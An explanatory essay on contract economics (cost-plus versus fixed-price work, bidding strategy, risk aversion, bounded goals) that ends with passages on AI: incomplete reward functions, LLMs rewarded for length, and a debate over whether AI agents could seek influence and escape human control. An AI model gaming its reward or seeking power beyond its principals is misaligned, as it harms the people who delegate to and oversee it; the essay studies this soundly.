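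Lockheed, with its roughly equal split, still cut overhead. An analyst on the 2012 call put the reductions at $1.2 billion over the previous few years, with another $1.1 billion due that year. Kubasik said the cost-cutting projects generally paid for themselves within 12 to 18 months, even though about half the savings went back to the government. So cost-plus work weakens the incentive to cut shared costs, but a firm that does a lot of it may still find the cuts worthwhile.

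The same-firm argument doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. It assumes that firms hold both kinds of contract while pursuing one set of aims, which they can do without manipulating their overhead.

### Bidding on what the contract leaves out

Contractors can also look for profit in the gaps in a contract. An *incomplete contract* doesn't say what the parties owe in every circumstance. Road repair contracts are often incomplete because engineers can't know exactly how much work a stretch of road will need until someone digs it up.

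In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (2007), Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis studied 414 paving contracts from California's transport department, Caltrans, in 1999 and 2000. Their data included 1,938 bids from 271 contractors, with a price for every item of work. Unusually, they also had the quantities that contractors used and the later changes to what Caltrans paid.

Caltrans publishes a list of items with estimated quantities. Each contractor names a price per unit for every item, and the lowest total at the estimated quantities normally wins. Caltrans then pays mostly for actual quantities, so a contractor who spots a mistake in the estimates can take advantage of it.

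Suppose the list has 25,000 tons of asphalt and 10,000 square yards of sidewalk. A contractor was going to bid $25 a ton and $9 a square yard. From the plans, it expects the job to need 5,000 more tons of asphalt and 3,000 fewer square yards of sidewalk, so it raises the asphalt price to $26.60 and lowers the sidewalk price to $5. The extra $40,000 for asphalt cancels the $40,000 off the sidewalk, so the total bid and the chance of winning stay the same. At the quantities it expects, the contractor gains 30,000 × $1.60 = $48,000 on asphalt and loses 7,000 × $4 = $28,000 on sidewalk, which leaves it $20,000 better off.

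Contractors did skew their bids like this, but not by much. The researchers compared each unit price with the engineers' estimate of a fair price, and found that an item on course to overrun by 10 per cent was priced only about a quarter of one per cent higher. In *Adaption Costs in Public Procurement Auctions*, a teaching exercise from a master's thesis, Collin ran a similar test on contracts from 1999 to 2005. The effect was larger but still small, with a price about 5 percentage points higher when the quantity doubled.

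Slight skewing of bids is only weak evidence that contractors have modest aims, because Caltrans can reject a bid with unusually high or low prices and renegotiate the price of an item that overruns by more than 25 per cent. An ambitious contractor that knew these rules might also skew its bids only slightly.

Contractors responded more to the trouble that changes cause. If a contractor expected an extra dollar for work it had already counted in its costs, competition should have led it to bid a dollar less. In Bajari and colleagues' estimates, however, each expected dollar of payment for extra work was associated with a bid 96 cents higher, and each expected dollar of deductions, which Caltrans makes for late or faulty work, with a bid $7.36 higher. The researchers attributed the difference to *adaptation costs*, such as disrupted schedules, haggling and lawsuits, which they put at about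 10 per cent of the winning bid on average. In the journal version, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) gave a range of 7.5 to 14 per cent and found that mark-ups from market power and private information were much smaller.

Jobs with many changes may have been harder in ways the data didn't capture, which would also raise the bids. The researchers tried to account for this by using the identity of the Caltrans engineer in charge, since some engineers approve changes more readily than others. They still found large adaptation costs.

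There is good evidence that contractors look for gaps in a contract and bid accordingly. It is less clear what this implies about how much they want. Even a contractor who wanted only to break even would raise its bid to cover the disputes it expected. Skewing prices is closer to pure profit-seeking, but the retired roofer might do that too if it got him his boat sooner.

### Whether a fixed fee makes a contractor's goal bounded

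Under cost plus a fixed fee the slope is zero, so the contractor earns 10 whatever the cost. This might seem to make its goal bounded, in which case a buyer could limit a contractor's aims just by choosing the right contract.

The objection confuses having enough with being unable to get more. A car salesperson on a flat salary gains nothing today by selling another car, but may want a pay rise as badly as anyone on commission. Likewise, the contractor doesn't care about cost because cost has no effect on its fee, but it may care a great deal about the fee. If the buyer offered 12 instead of 10, or a second job for another 10, a contractor with an open goal would accept. On *n* jobs at 10 each it earns 10*n*, which rises with *n* even though the slope of fee against cost is zero on each job.

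Wanting more jobs can also make the contractor care about cost again. Suppose its crew can do only one job at a time and many customers are waiting. If each job takes six months, the contractor earns two fees a year, or 20. If each takes four months, it earns three, or 30. It therefore has a reason to work quickly, even though no single contract rewards speed. If no other work is in sight, it has a reason to linger, because the current buyer is paying wages that the contractor would otherwise have to cover itself or avoid by laying people off.

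Harmon and Arnold cited earlier research showing that defence firms keep more engineers than their current work requires. One likely reason is that a firm needs a design team to win the next development contract, and rebuilding a team is expensive. The government may also repay the cost of the idle engineers as overhead. The firm therefore has a good commercial reason to keep them, even though doing so looks like indifference to cost on the current contract.

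The fee is also fixed only for the current contract. If the parties set the next fee as a percentage of expected cost, a contractor that does this job cheaply may earn less on the next one. A firm that plans to stay in business then has some reason to prefer higher costs, even though its fee on this job won't change. The retired roofer doesn't have that reason if he plans to collect his fee of 10 and go sailing, but he has no reason to save the buyer money either, so his bills could easily look the same as the firm's.

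## What payment terms do reveal

Buyers and contractors don't choose a form of contract at random, so their choice is evidence, mostly about the job. It can also hint at what the contractor knows about its own costs, how much risk it can tolerate and, occasionally, how much it cares about the work. Any of these is easy to mistake for a limit on what the contractor wants.

### The job

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, modelled a buyer who chooses how detailed to make a building's plans and how to pay for the work. Detailed plans are expensive, but sketchy ones leave more to renegotiate once work starts. In the model, the buyer does better with cost-plus when a project is more complex.

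Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, gave a shorter version of the reasoning. The contractor's incentive to save under a fixed price makes the work cheaper by some amount *S*. But if the plans turn out to have left something out, the contractor won't do the extra work until the buyer agrees to pay for it, and the two sides haggle. Under cost-plus, the contractor does the work and adds it to the bill. Let *F* be the extra loss to the buyer from haggling under a fixed price, and *p* the chance that the plans have left something out. Cost-plus is better for the buyer when

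*p* × *F* > *S*.

Suppose a fixed price would save 10 and haggling over a surprise would cost 40, so the two forms are equally good when *p*, the chance of a surprise, is 0.25. For a new garage roof, the chance may be 0.05. The expected loss from haggling is then only 2, and the fixed price is better. For the 200-year-old farmhouse, the chance may be 0.6, which raises the expected loss to 24 and makes cost-plus better. The buyer could reduce that chance by paying someone to lift the tiles and survey the timbers first, but each improvement in the plans costs more on a complicated building than on a simple one. Complicated jobs therefore tend to have incomplete plans and cost-plus payment.

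The 2003 study compared this reasoning with building contracts from Northern California. Competitive bidding usually goes with a fixed price, and negotiation with cost-plus. Private buyers were more likely to negotiate when a project was complicated and when contractors were busy, and they tended to choose larger, more experienced firms when they did. The law also affected the choice between bidding and negotiation. Public buyers, whose rules strongly favour bidding, used open bidding for 97 per cent of their non-residential projects in the region between 1995 and 2000. Private buyers used it for only 18 per cent of theirs and negotiated 44 per cent. So a fixed price may reveal more about the customer than about the contractor.

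Even the size of the fee is a poor sign of modest aims. Bajari and colleagues pointed out that giving a cost-plus job to whoever asks for the smallest fee can be disastrous, because an efficient contractor may have better offers elsewhere and hold out for more. The lowest bidder might simply have the fewest other customers.

### The Defense Department's contracts

Brown, Kim and Roberts (2015), in *Product Characteristics, Market Conditions and Contract Type*, tested the link between complexity and contract form on US Defense Department contracts from fiscal years 2004 to 2008. They picked 29 things that the department buys, from rubbish collection to submarines. Procurement staff gave each one two scores from 1 to 5, one for how hard it is to specify and one for how much specialised investment it requires. Only 99 people gave ratings, a response rate below 5 per cent. The two scores added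 up to 3.08 for rubbish collection, 4.97 for legal services and 9.01 for submarines.

About 26 per cent of the contracts were cost-reimbursement, a category in which the researchers included contracts that pay by the hour. In their main analysis of 2,420 contracts, each extra point of complexity multiplied the odds of cost reimbursement by about 3.07. If 9 per cent of the contracts for one product were cost-reimbursement, the figure for a product one point more complex would be about 23 per cent. The multiplier fell to 2.55 when the researchers left out the department's share of each product's sales, which was closely related to complexity.

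Every landscaping contract in the sample had a fixed price, while 92 per cent of the contracts for advanced weapons development were cost-reimbursement. Procurement staff rated guided missiles almost as complex as advanced weapons development, yet more than 70 per cent of the missile contracts had a fixed price. Brown and colleagues suggested that the department buys many missiles after development has finished, when both sides know roughly what a missile costs to make. Their example was the JDAM, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. It was once cutting-edge, and the department now buys it in bulk at a fixed price.

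When they added a rough marker for routine production, their model predicted the contract form correctly in 82 per cent of cases. Guessing "fixed price" every time would have been right in about 74 per cent, so the model is a useful improvement but far from a complete explanation. Bargaining power may account for some of the rest. After allowing for complexity, the researchers found fewer cost-reimbursement contracts for products where the department made up a larger share of the market.

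Contractors' goals might also explain some of it, and the study can't rule this out because it didn't measure them. In the earlier inequality, a contractor's goal affects *S*, because a fixed price saves nothing if the contractor has no use for extra profit. A buyer who knew that the contractor had no use for it would have less reason to offer a fixed price. A homeowner might know that much about a local roofer, but federal officials settle the contract form before they invite bids, so they can't tailor it to the winner's goal. A contractor's goal can still affect whether it bids on the form they chose.

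### What the contractor knows about its costs

A buyer or regulator that can't tell an efficient firm from an inefficient one can offer a menu of contracts and let the firm choose. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out the theory in 1986. In an account of Tirole's Nobel-winning work, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) described this approach as a way for a regulator to make up for not knowing a firm's costs.

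In a simplified example with invented numbers, a job costs an efficient firm 100 and an inefficient firm 120. Either firm can save 15 by working harder, but it would need 5 to make up for the extra effort, which it can't bill for. The buyer doesn't know which kind of firm it is dealing with, so it offers a choice between a fixed price of 93 and cost-plus with a fee of 2. Under cost-plus, neither firm makes the extra effort.

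| Firm | Net gain at the fixed price | Net gain under cost-plus | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 93 − 85 − 5 = 3 | 2 | Fixed price |
| Inefficient | 93 − 105 − 5 = −17 | 2 | Cost-plus |

With the menu, the buyer pays 93 to an efficient firm and 122 to an inefficient one, or 107.5 on average if the two are equally likely. If the buyer offered only a fixed price, it would have to offer 110 to be sure of getting the job done. If it offered only cost-plus, it would pay 112 on average. The menu is cheaper than either, and the firm reveals whether it is efficient by choosing from it.

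In slides for his Nobel lecture, Tirole (2018) paired cost-plus with high cost and low profit, and a fixed price with low cost and high profit. He added that buyers can't have both low cost and low profit. In the example, the buyer must leave the efficient firm a gain of at least 2, because that firm could always choose cost-plus and make less effort. According to *In praise of the economics of regulation* (2018), an article from the economics consultancy Oxera, British regulators such as Ofgem, the energy regulator, have used menus of this kind.

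Both firms in the table want as much as they can get, yet they choose different forms. A bounded goal could also affect the choice. If the retired roofer were efficient and needed only 2 more for his boat, he would be equally happy with both offers and might well take cost-plus. But the buyer would then conclude that his costs were high. It could recognise his choice as a sign of modest aims only if it already knew his costs, and then it would not have needed the menu.

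### How much risk the contractor can stand

A contractor may also turn down a fixed price because it can't afford to be wrong about the cost. *Maintaining a Healthy U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Besser, 2025), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, described a growing reluctance among large defence firms to develop new weapons at a fixed price. Boeing lost billions of dollars on fixed-price programmes, including the KC-46 tanker aircraft and the replacement for Air Force One, and its chief financial officer said the company did not intend to sign any more fixed-price development contracts. L3Harris's leadership said the industry was increasingly unwilling to bid on them. Northrop Grumman reported losing more than a billion dollars on a fixed-price contract for early production.

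Economists call someone *risk-averse* if they would accept a somewhat lower average return for more certainty, and *risk-neutral* if they care only about the average. Besser followed the usual practice of treating the government as close to risk-neutral, because it can spread its losses over many programmes, and contractors as risk-averse, because a few bad projects could ruin them.

Suppose a job is equally likely to cost 90 or 130. The average cost is 110, and a risk-neutral contractor would take the job at any price above that. A risk-averse contractor might insist on 118. The extra 8 is a *risk premium*, and the buyer pays it whether or not the job overruns. If the contractor's premium is more than the buyer will pay, there is no contract. This is a serious problem for a government that may have only two or three firms able to build a submarine or a fighter aircraft.

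The thesis reviews theory and policy and doesn't measure any firm's attitude to risk. A simpler possible explanation for Boeing's refusal is that its managers now expect these contracts to lose money on average, and a risk-neutral firm would refuse them for that reason too. The reluctance also concerns development work in particular, so it partly reflects the type of work and not just the firm.

Besser's contractors are risk-averse and try to maximise profit, and the two are compatible. A company may refuse a gamble that could cost it five billion dollars and still want to earn another five billion as much as ever.

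### Attachment to the work

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, studied organisations such as charities and public agencies, whose staff often believe in the organisation's purpose. They found that matching people to a mission they share reduces the need for *high-powered incentives*, meaning pay that depends strongly on results, but can also entrench conservatism in a bureaucracy.

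A church that needs its tower repaired could hire either of two stonemasons. A week of extra care would give a better result, but the week is worth 4 to each mason. One mason is indifferent to the church and will take the extra care only for a bonus of more than 4. The other sings in its choir and values a well-repaired tower at 5, so she will take the extra care for a flat fee. If the churchwardens know this, they don't need to offer her a bonus. An outsider who learned of the flat fee might then suspect that the mason cared about the building.

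A flat fee on top of costs would only raise a suspicion that the mason is attached to the work, since the churchwardens might equally have chosen it because nobody knew what was wrong with the tower. Attachment is also different from having a bounded goal. The mason may want only this tower repaired, or she may want to save every medieval church in the country. A medical charity whose staff want to end malaria may need very little in bonuses, but it will still have work to do when its current grant ends.

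### Weighing the form as evidence

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Here the hypotheses are that the contractor's goal is bounded and that it is open, and the observation is the form it signed:

likelihood ratio = P(form | bounded goal) / P(form | open goal).

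The observer multiplies their starting odds by this ratio. Even odds and a ratio of 3 give odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a bounded goal. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the observation is not evidence for either hypothesis over the other.

It is possible for the ratio to differ from 1 for reasons that have nothing to do with how contractors with different goals choose between forms. Suppose that contractors with bounded goals take more simple jobs, perhaps because they like to be home by five. The figures are invented, and the form depends only on the job:

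| Contractor's goal | Share of its jobs that are simple | Fixed price on simple jobs | Fixed price on complex jobs | Fixed price overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 80% | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Open | 50% | 90% | 20% | 55% |

Someone who knew only that a contractor had signed at a fixed price would get a likelihood ratio of 76/55, or about 1.4. Starting from even odds, they would end up 58 per cent confident that its goal was bounded. If they also knew that the job was a garage roof, the ratio would be 1, because a fixed price would be 90 per cent likely whether or not the goal was bounded. Any evidence about the goal comes from the job, so the payment terms add nothing once the job is known.

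The same goes for risk. If contractors with bounded goals were more often small firms that couldn't survive a big loss, cost-plus contracts would be more common among them. But the difference could disappear among firms equally able to bear a loss.

None of these studies measured contractors' goals, so the true ratio is unknown. We have good reason to expect it to be close to 1 once we account for the job and the risk. Federal officials normally choose the payment form before they know who the contractor will be. Lockheed used both forms at once. The White House's April 2026 order favouring fixed prices will presumably increase their share without changing what any contractor wants.

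Where contractors choose their own payment terms, there is probably still a small difference between those with bounded goals and those without, but its direction isn't obvious. A contractor that wants as much profit as possible may prefer a fixed price because it keeps any savings. A contractor that only needs to cover the year's bills may prefer cost-plus because the fee is safe, or a fixed price because there is less paperwork. If bounded contractors signed cost-plus contracts 30 per cent of the time and the others 26 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.15. An observer who thought a contractor was 50 per cent likely to be bounded would raise that to 54 per cent after seeing it sign a cost-plus contract, which is too small a change to base much on.

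### Whether avoiding risk is a sign of having enough

The best objection to accounting for risk in this way is that a dislike of risk may itself be a symptom of satiation. People who choose a small certain gain over a chance of a large one often seem to find the small gain enough. If so, holding attitudes to risk constant would remove the evidence we were looking for.

To test this, suppose a contractor has wealth of 100 and can do only one of two jobs. The fixed-price job is equally likely to bring a profit of 30 or a loss of 10, for an average profit of 10. The cost-plus job brings a certain profit of 9. The contractor chooses the job with the higher expected utility, where utility is a function of *w*, its wealth after the job.

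The table compares three utility functions. The natural logarithm of wealth, ln(*w*), keeps rising without limit as wealth grows. The function min(*w*, 200) equals wealth up to 200 and then stays at 200, so the contractor gains nothing from wealth beyond that point. The function min(*w*, 105) is capped in the same way at 105.

| Utility | Fixed-price job | Cost-plus job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
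| ln(*w*) | ½ × ln 130 + ½ × ln 90 = 4.684 | ln 109 = 4.691 | Cost-plus |
| min(*w*, 200) | ½ × 130 + ½ × 90 = 110 | 109 | Fixed price |
| min(*w*, 105) | ½ × 105 + ½ × 90 = 97.5 | 105 | Cost-plus |

The contractor with no ceiling avoids the risk, and the one with a ceiling at 200 accepts it, so treating cost-plus as a sign of satiation would misclassify both.

A contractor with logarithmic utility chooses cost-plus because each additional unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. Relative to starting wealth, winning the gamble adds 0.262 to utility and losing it subtracts 0.105, for an average gain of about 0.079, which is less than the 0.086 added by the certain 9. But additional wealth always adds some utility. At a wealth of a million, another unit still adds about a millionth, and the contractor would take it if it cost nothing.

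A ceiling at 200 is too high to affect this choice, because neither job could bring the contractor's wealth above 130. Its utility is a straight line up to 200, so it takes the job with the higher average payoff. A ceiling at 105 does affect the choice, because 25 of the possible gain of 30 would be useless. The objection is therefore right that a contractor just short of having enough has a reason to avoid risk. But its choice looks exactly like that of the contractor with no ceiling. *Curvature*, which is how quickly extra wealth loses value, and a ceiling, beyond which extra wealth has no value, are different properties, and either can cause a dislike of risk.

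The choice also depends on the contractor's wealth. If it had 1,000 and the same utility, ln(*w*), the fixed-price job would be as good as a certain gain of about 9.8, so it would prefer that job to the certain 9. A small firm could therefore start with cost-plus contracts and move to fixed-price ones as it grew, without changing its goal.

An observer who could vary the offer could tell the two cost-plus contractors apart. If the possible profit on the fixed-price job rose from 30 to 33, the contractor with logarithmic utility and wealth of 100 would switch to it. The contractor with a ceiling at 105 would not switch even for a possible profit of a million, because it has no use for profit beyond the first 5. A single signed contract doesn't distinguish them, because it records a choice from only one set of offers, and both chose cost-plus from that set.

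## Whether contractors' own aims are bounded, and what else keeps them to the job

Most of these examples assumed that the contractor wants as much profit as possible. Economists often assume the same when they model a firm, as Harmon and Arnold did with defence contractors. The assumption lets economists predict what a firm will do from its costs and the terms of its contract. But it isn't a finding about what the people who run firms want, and some evidence suggests that many of them want rather less.

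Even ambitious roofers leave when the roof is finished, so something other than modest aims must be keeping them to the job.

### Profit maximisation as an assumption

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that firms couldn't maximise profit because managers don't know all their options and looking for more takes time. He proposed that firms satisfice instead, settling for a plan that is good enough. Armstrong's satisficers take their name from his term.

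In Simon's account, the profit a firm will accept can change. If a roofing firm is content with a profit of 10 on each job but keeps finding plans that yield 12, it comes to expect 12, and after a few bad years it may settle for 8. The firm regularly accepts less than it could get, but there may be no amount that would satisfy it permanently. It limits how hard it searches, which is different from limiting how much it wants.

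The usual defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit comes from Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953, who argued that competition drives out firms whose decisions stray too far from the most profitable ones. The survivors then behave as if they maximised profit, whether their decisions came from calculation, habit or luck.

That may be good enough for predicting prices, but it helps little in working out a firm's goals. If competition forces every roofer in town to keep costs down, the roofer who wants a boat and the firm that wants every roof in the county will both do so. Their thrift reveals even less about their aims than it would in a less competitive market.

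Competition can also favour owners who care about things other than money. Suppose two equally skilled roofers could each earn 40,000 a year working for someone else. One would run his own business only if it paid at least that much. The other likes being her own boss and would do it for 35,000, so she can charge her customers 5,000 a year less in total. If only one of them can stay in business, it will probably be the one who isn't maximising her income.

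### Taxi drivers and the daily target

The best-known evidence of people working until they have earned a set amount comes from New York taxi drivers. A driver who doesn't own a cab usually leases one for a 12-hour shift at a fixed fee, pays for the fuel, keeps all the fares and can stop early. This gives the driver the same incentive as a fixed-price contract, because the driver keeps every extra dollar earned or saved.

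In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), Camerer, Babcock and colleagues tested whether drivers work longer on days when the work pays better. A driver who stops at a daily earnings target works less on those days. To earn $240, the driver works 12 hours on a day that pays $20 an hour and 8 hours on a day that pays $30. The driver earns $480 for those 20 hours, but would have earned $500 by working ten hours each day.

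Economists measure this response as an *elasticity*, roughly the percentage change in hours worked for each 1% change in hourly earnings. A strict daily earnings target implies an elasticity of −1. Camerer and colleagues analysed three small sets of records, the largest covering 1,044 shifts. They found a significantly negative elasticity in two of them, and an average of about −1 for inexperienced drivers.

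In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, the economist Henry Farber disputed this finding. He reasoned that one good day makes little difference to a driver's long-run finances, so the hours already worked should affect the decision to stop much more than the day's takings.

In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, Farber (2014) later used far better data, the electronic records of all the city's taxi trips from 2009 to 2013. He estimated elasticities from about 5 million shifts by 8,802 randomly chosen drivers.

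Farber first had to deal with errors in the recorded hours. Hourly earnings are the day's income divided by the hours worked, so an error in the hours changes the hourly figure in the opposite direction. If a driver earns $240 in 8 hours but the record shows 10, the day looks like a long one at $24 an hour instead of a short one at $30. Enough errors of this kind would make ordinary drivers look like target earners. Camerer and colleagues corrected for this using other drivers' earnings on the same day, but sometimes they had few other drivers to go by. Farber made a similar correction using a separate sample of thousands of drivers.

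His estimate of the elasticity was about +0.59, so drivers worked roughly 6 per cent longer when hourly earnings were unexpectedly 10 per cent higher. The elasticity was 0.37 on day shifts and 0.63 on night shifts, when drivers have more freedom to decide when to stop. Without the correction, the overall estimate was about −0.1, still far from −1.

Farber also tested the popular idea that taxis are hard to find in the rain because drivers reach their earnings targets early and go home. About 7 per cent fewer cabs were working in wet hours, but drivers earned no more per hour, apparently because slow traffic cancelled out the extra demand. Drivers therefore weren't reaching any target sooner. Farber thought some stopped because they disliked driving in the rain.

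Other economists have found signs of income targets among taxi drivers, including in New York. Farber's estimate fell to 0.38 on days when earnings were very close to what drivers would have expected, which is when a target should have the most influence. But it was still positive, and his data were much better than those in the earlier work, so most New York drivers probably don't work to a strict daily target.

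Even if drivers did stop at a daily target, that wouldn't show that they had enough money. In the model Farber tested, a dollar beyond the target is worth less to the driver than a dollar below it, but it is still worth something. Suppose each dollar is worth 1⅓ units to the driver up to the target and ⅔ of a unit after it, and the driver needs 25 units to make up for another hour of driving. At $30 an hour, the hour is worth 40 units below the target and 20 above it, so the driver stops on reaching the target. At $45 an hour, it is worth 30 units even above the target, so the driver carries on. The target is therefore more like a logarithmic utility function, in which each extra dollar is worth less, than like a ceiling on how much money the driver wants. The driver also starts again from zero the next day, much as the fruit picker's rent comes due each week.

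A positive elasticity doesn't show that drivers want unlimited money either. Someone driving only to pay for a boat should also work longest on the best days, because that pays for the boat in the fewest hours.

Farber's results give some support to Alchian and Friedman. New drivers with lower elasticities were more likely to leave the trade, and those who stayed learned to work more when it paid better. The trade seems to keep drivers who choose their hours well, but these drivers don't necessarily want more money than those who left.

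### Small businesses and capped profits

Hurst and Pugsley (2011), in *What Do Small Businesses Do?*, examined a survey of Americans who were starting a business. About three-quarters said they wanted a business they could manage alone or with a few key employees, and about a quarter wanted one that was as large as possible. More of them gave reasons such as flexible hours or being their own boss than said they wanted to make money.

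People's stated intentions aren't always reliable, especially before they have run the business. People can also want a small firm without wanting a limited income. A plumber who would hate to manage twenty people might happily charge twice as much. Still, the survey is good evidence against the premise that every contractor wants to grow without limit, and it covers the kind of business most homeowners hire.

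A company can also limit its investors' returns without limiting its own aims. In 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research organisation, created a company that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit.

OpenAI's stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. The caps on investors' returns did not limit that mission, and the non-profit could have used any amount of money to pursue it. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the arrangement with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in which investors hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The non-profit kept control and a stake of about a quarter, and the stated mission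 did not change when the caps were removed.

### Signs that a contractor has had enough

A contractor's behaviour over time might reveal satiation, though a single signed contract can't. The most useful evidence is a contractor turning down well-paid work while its crew is idle. A contractor with a busy crew may refuse only because it has no time. Even an idle contractor may refuse because the job is unpleasant or risky, or because it hopes for a better price, so it helps to see whether a higher offer changes its mind.

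A contractor's behavior after a windfall, or after reaching a target it set itself, is also informative. The table compares three roofers. The first works only to buy a boat, the second likes money but also likes time off, and the third wants the largest roofing firm in the county.

| What happens | Only wants the boat | Likes money and time off | Wants the largest firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherits the price of the boat | Stops taking jobs | Probably works somewhat less | Buys a second van |
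| Finishes paying for the boat, then gets a good offer with the crew idle | Refuses | Accepts if the pay makes up for the lost time | Accepts |
| Gets an offer of twice as much for the same job | Still refuses | Is more likely to accept | Would have accepted the first offer |

The second roofer is easy to mistake for the first, because both may work less when they have more money. Ashenfelter, Doran and Schaller, whose work Farber cites, studied New York taxi drivers after two permanent fare increases and estimated an elasticity of −0.2. If hourly earnings rose by 10 per cent, drivers would work about 2 per cent fewer hours and still take home nearly 8 per cent more, so they would take part of the increase as time off but most of it as money.

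In standard economic theory, people work until another hour's pay is worth less to them than another hour of their own time. Someone who goes home at five may therefore still have unmet wants but prefer dinner to another hour's wages. Even a roofer who works only to buy a boat may want more once he is sailing it, such as a longer voyage, a better mooring or a bigger boat.

The homeowner has no reason to care why the roofer went home, but the reason matters to anyone using the roofer as an example of a bounded goal. Most people have several wants and limited time, so they stop pursuing one to make time for the others, even when they still want more of it. A worker with a single open-ended want and no need for food or rest would not have that reason to stop.

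### What keeps an ambitious contractor to the job

The firm that wants to do every roof in the county has several reasons to finish this one and leave. If it took the deposit and disappeared, the homeowner could sue. If it demanded twice the price halfway through, the homeowner could find another roofer. Neighbours would hear about either and might take their own jobs elsewhere. The firm also has very limited power, and its six employees could hardly seize the house and hold it against the police.

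Suppose the firm could gain 30 by leaving out a waterproof layer, and expects to earn 10 on each of its next eight jobs in the area. If it lost half of those jobs because of the leak, it would lose 40, so it does better by building the roof properly. The retired roofer has no later jobs to lose, because this is his last one before he goes sailing. If he is still 30 short of the price of the boat, his reputation gives him much less reason to include the layer. He may include it anyway because he is honest or afraid of a lawsuit.

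A contractor can behave well because it wants more work, and a bounded goal can weaken this restraint. Contractors' good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence that their aims are modest.

These restraints also cover things the contract doesn't mention. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a person hired to carry boxes across a room with a robot that learns the same task. The robot's *reward function*, the rule that scores its behaviour, gives it points only for moving boxes. When a vase appears in the way, the robot has no reason to avoid it and knocks it over. The person walks round it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases.

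A contractor who broke a vase while working might have to pay for it, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed. Courts and social custom fill the gaps in her contract with implied terms, and she knows roughly what those terms are. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that reward functions are incomplete for many of the same reasons as contracts. Designers can't think of everything, more detail takes time and money, and some of what they care about is too hard to specify or measure.

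A general rule such as "disturb as little as possible" doesn't solve the problem. If the boxes hold medical supplies for badly injured patients, the robot should probably break the vase, but perhaps not if the patients consider the vase sacred. People handle such cases by judging what their community would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that outside penalties, such as damages or loss of business, would be hard to apply to an AI. They thought it more promising to design an AI that predicts what a community would judge wrongful and counts such actions as a loss, somewhat as shame does for people. The designers would have to get both the predictions and the size of the loss right.

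Another remedy economists have for incomplete contracts is to let the agent own the results. Farber described the taxi lease as having "sold the firm to the worker", because the driver bears the costs and keeps the takings. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observed that the equivalent for a robot would be to give it the true human utility function. That would solve the problem, but nobody knows how to write that function down, which is why the reward was incomplete.

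*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applied the same view to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. A developer who wants helpful answers may end up rewarding long ones, because the scoring system rates longer answers as more helpful. The researchers recommended drawing on social norms, economics and law to fill such gaps, but deliberately left the technical details to later work.

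### Whether theories of delegation tell against an AI catastrophe

Economists call someone who delegates work a *principal* and the person who does it an *agent*. An agent whose actions are hard to observe can often earn an *agency rent*, meaning more than the principal would have to pay if they could see everything.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, gave the example of a mine owner who can't see how hard a miner works. The miner finds either $500 or $2,000 of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one-third to two-thirds. On a flat wage the miner doesn't work hard, and the owner expects $1,000 before paying him. With a bonus of $100 for the larger find, the miner works hard and the owner expects about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

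Suppose the extra effort costs the miner the equivalent of $33. His expected bonus is $67, about twice what the owner would have to pay if the owner could watch him work. The difference, about $34, is his agency rent, which is small compared with the $1,500 of gold the owner can expect.

In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on such problems gives little support to fears of an AI catastrophe. He was responding to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a world in which AI systems pursue things that are easy to measure, such as profits or few complaints, at the expense of what people really want. In this scenario, some systems come to seek influence, and people eventually lose control.

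Hanson thought it plausible that losses from poor delegation grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If the principal loses 10 when an agent produces 100, the principal might lose 20 when an agent produces 200, but would still keep 180 rather than 90. For people to end up worse off, the losses would have to grow much faster than the gains.

Researchers have identified many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, and agents who are difficult to replace or can coordinate with one another. According to Hanson, they have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. In most models, agents are already perfectly rational, and agency rents are typically modest. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would on average do worse with more capable ones. He thinks anyone who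 expects AI to be radically different has to explain why.

Stuart Armstrong's reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, took up the example of the child monarch. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, who became Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents in places where strong institutions punish the worst behaviour. Hanson's argument therefore assumes that institutions or rivals could also stop powerful AI agents from abusing their position.

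Armstrong's cases show that delegation can end in disaster, but not how often it does. One commenter pointed out that the useful comparison is between child and adult rulers. If advisers deposed both equally often, the child's lesser wisdom might not matter much. Armstrong gave no figures for either.

His point about institutions is stronger, as the mine example helps to show. The miner can only work hard or take it easy. However intelligent he is, he can't bribe the guards and take over the mine, because the model doesn't give him that option. Perfect rationality only helps him choose between the two options he has, but a highly capable AI might find options that its principal had never considered. Another commenter noted that if no one has found that smarter agents are worse, that may mean only that no one has modelled the question.

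Two researchers followed up on the dispute in 2020 by searching the literature and talking to contract theorists. They found only two papers in which the principal was less able to reason than the agent. Most models also assume that courts will enforce the contract and that the principal knows everything the agent could do, so they can't be used to estimate how likely an unforeseen action is. The results depend heavily on the details of each model, so they don't transfer easily to other situations.

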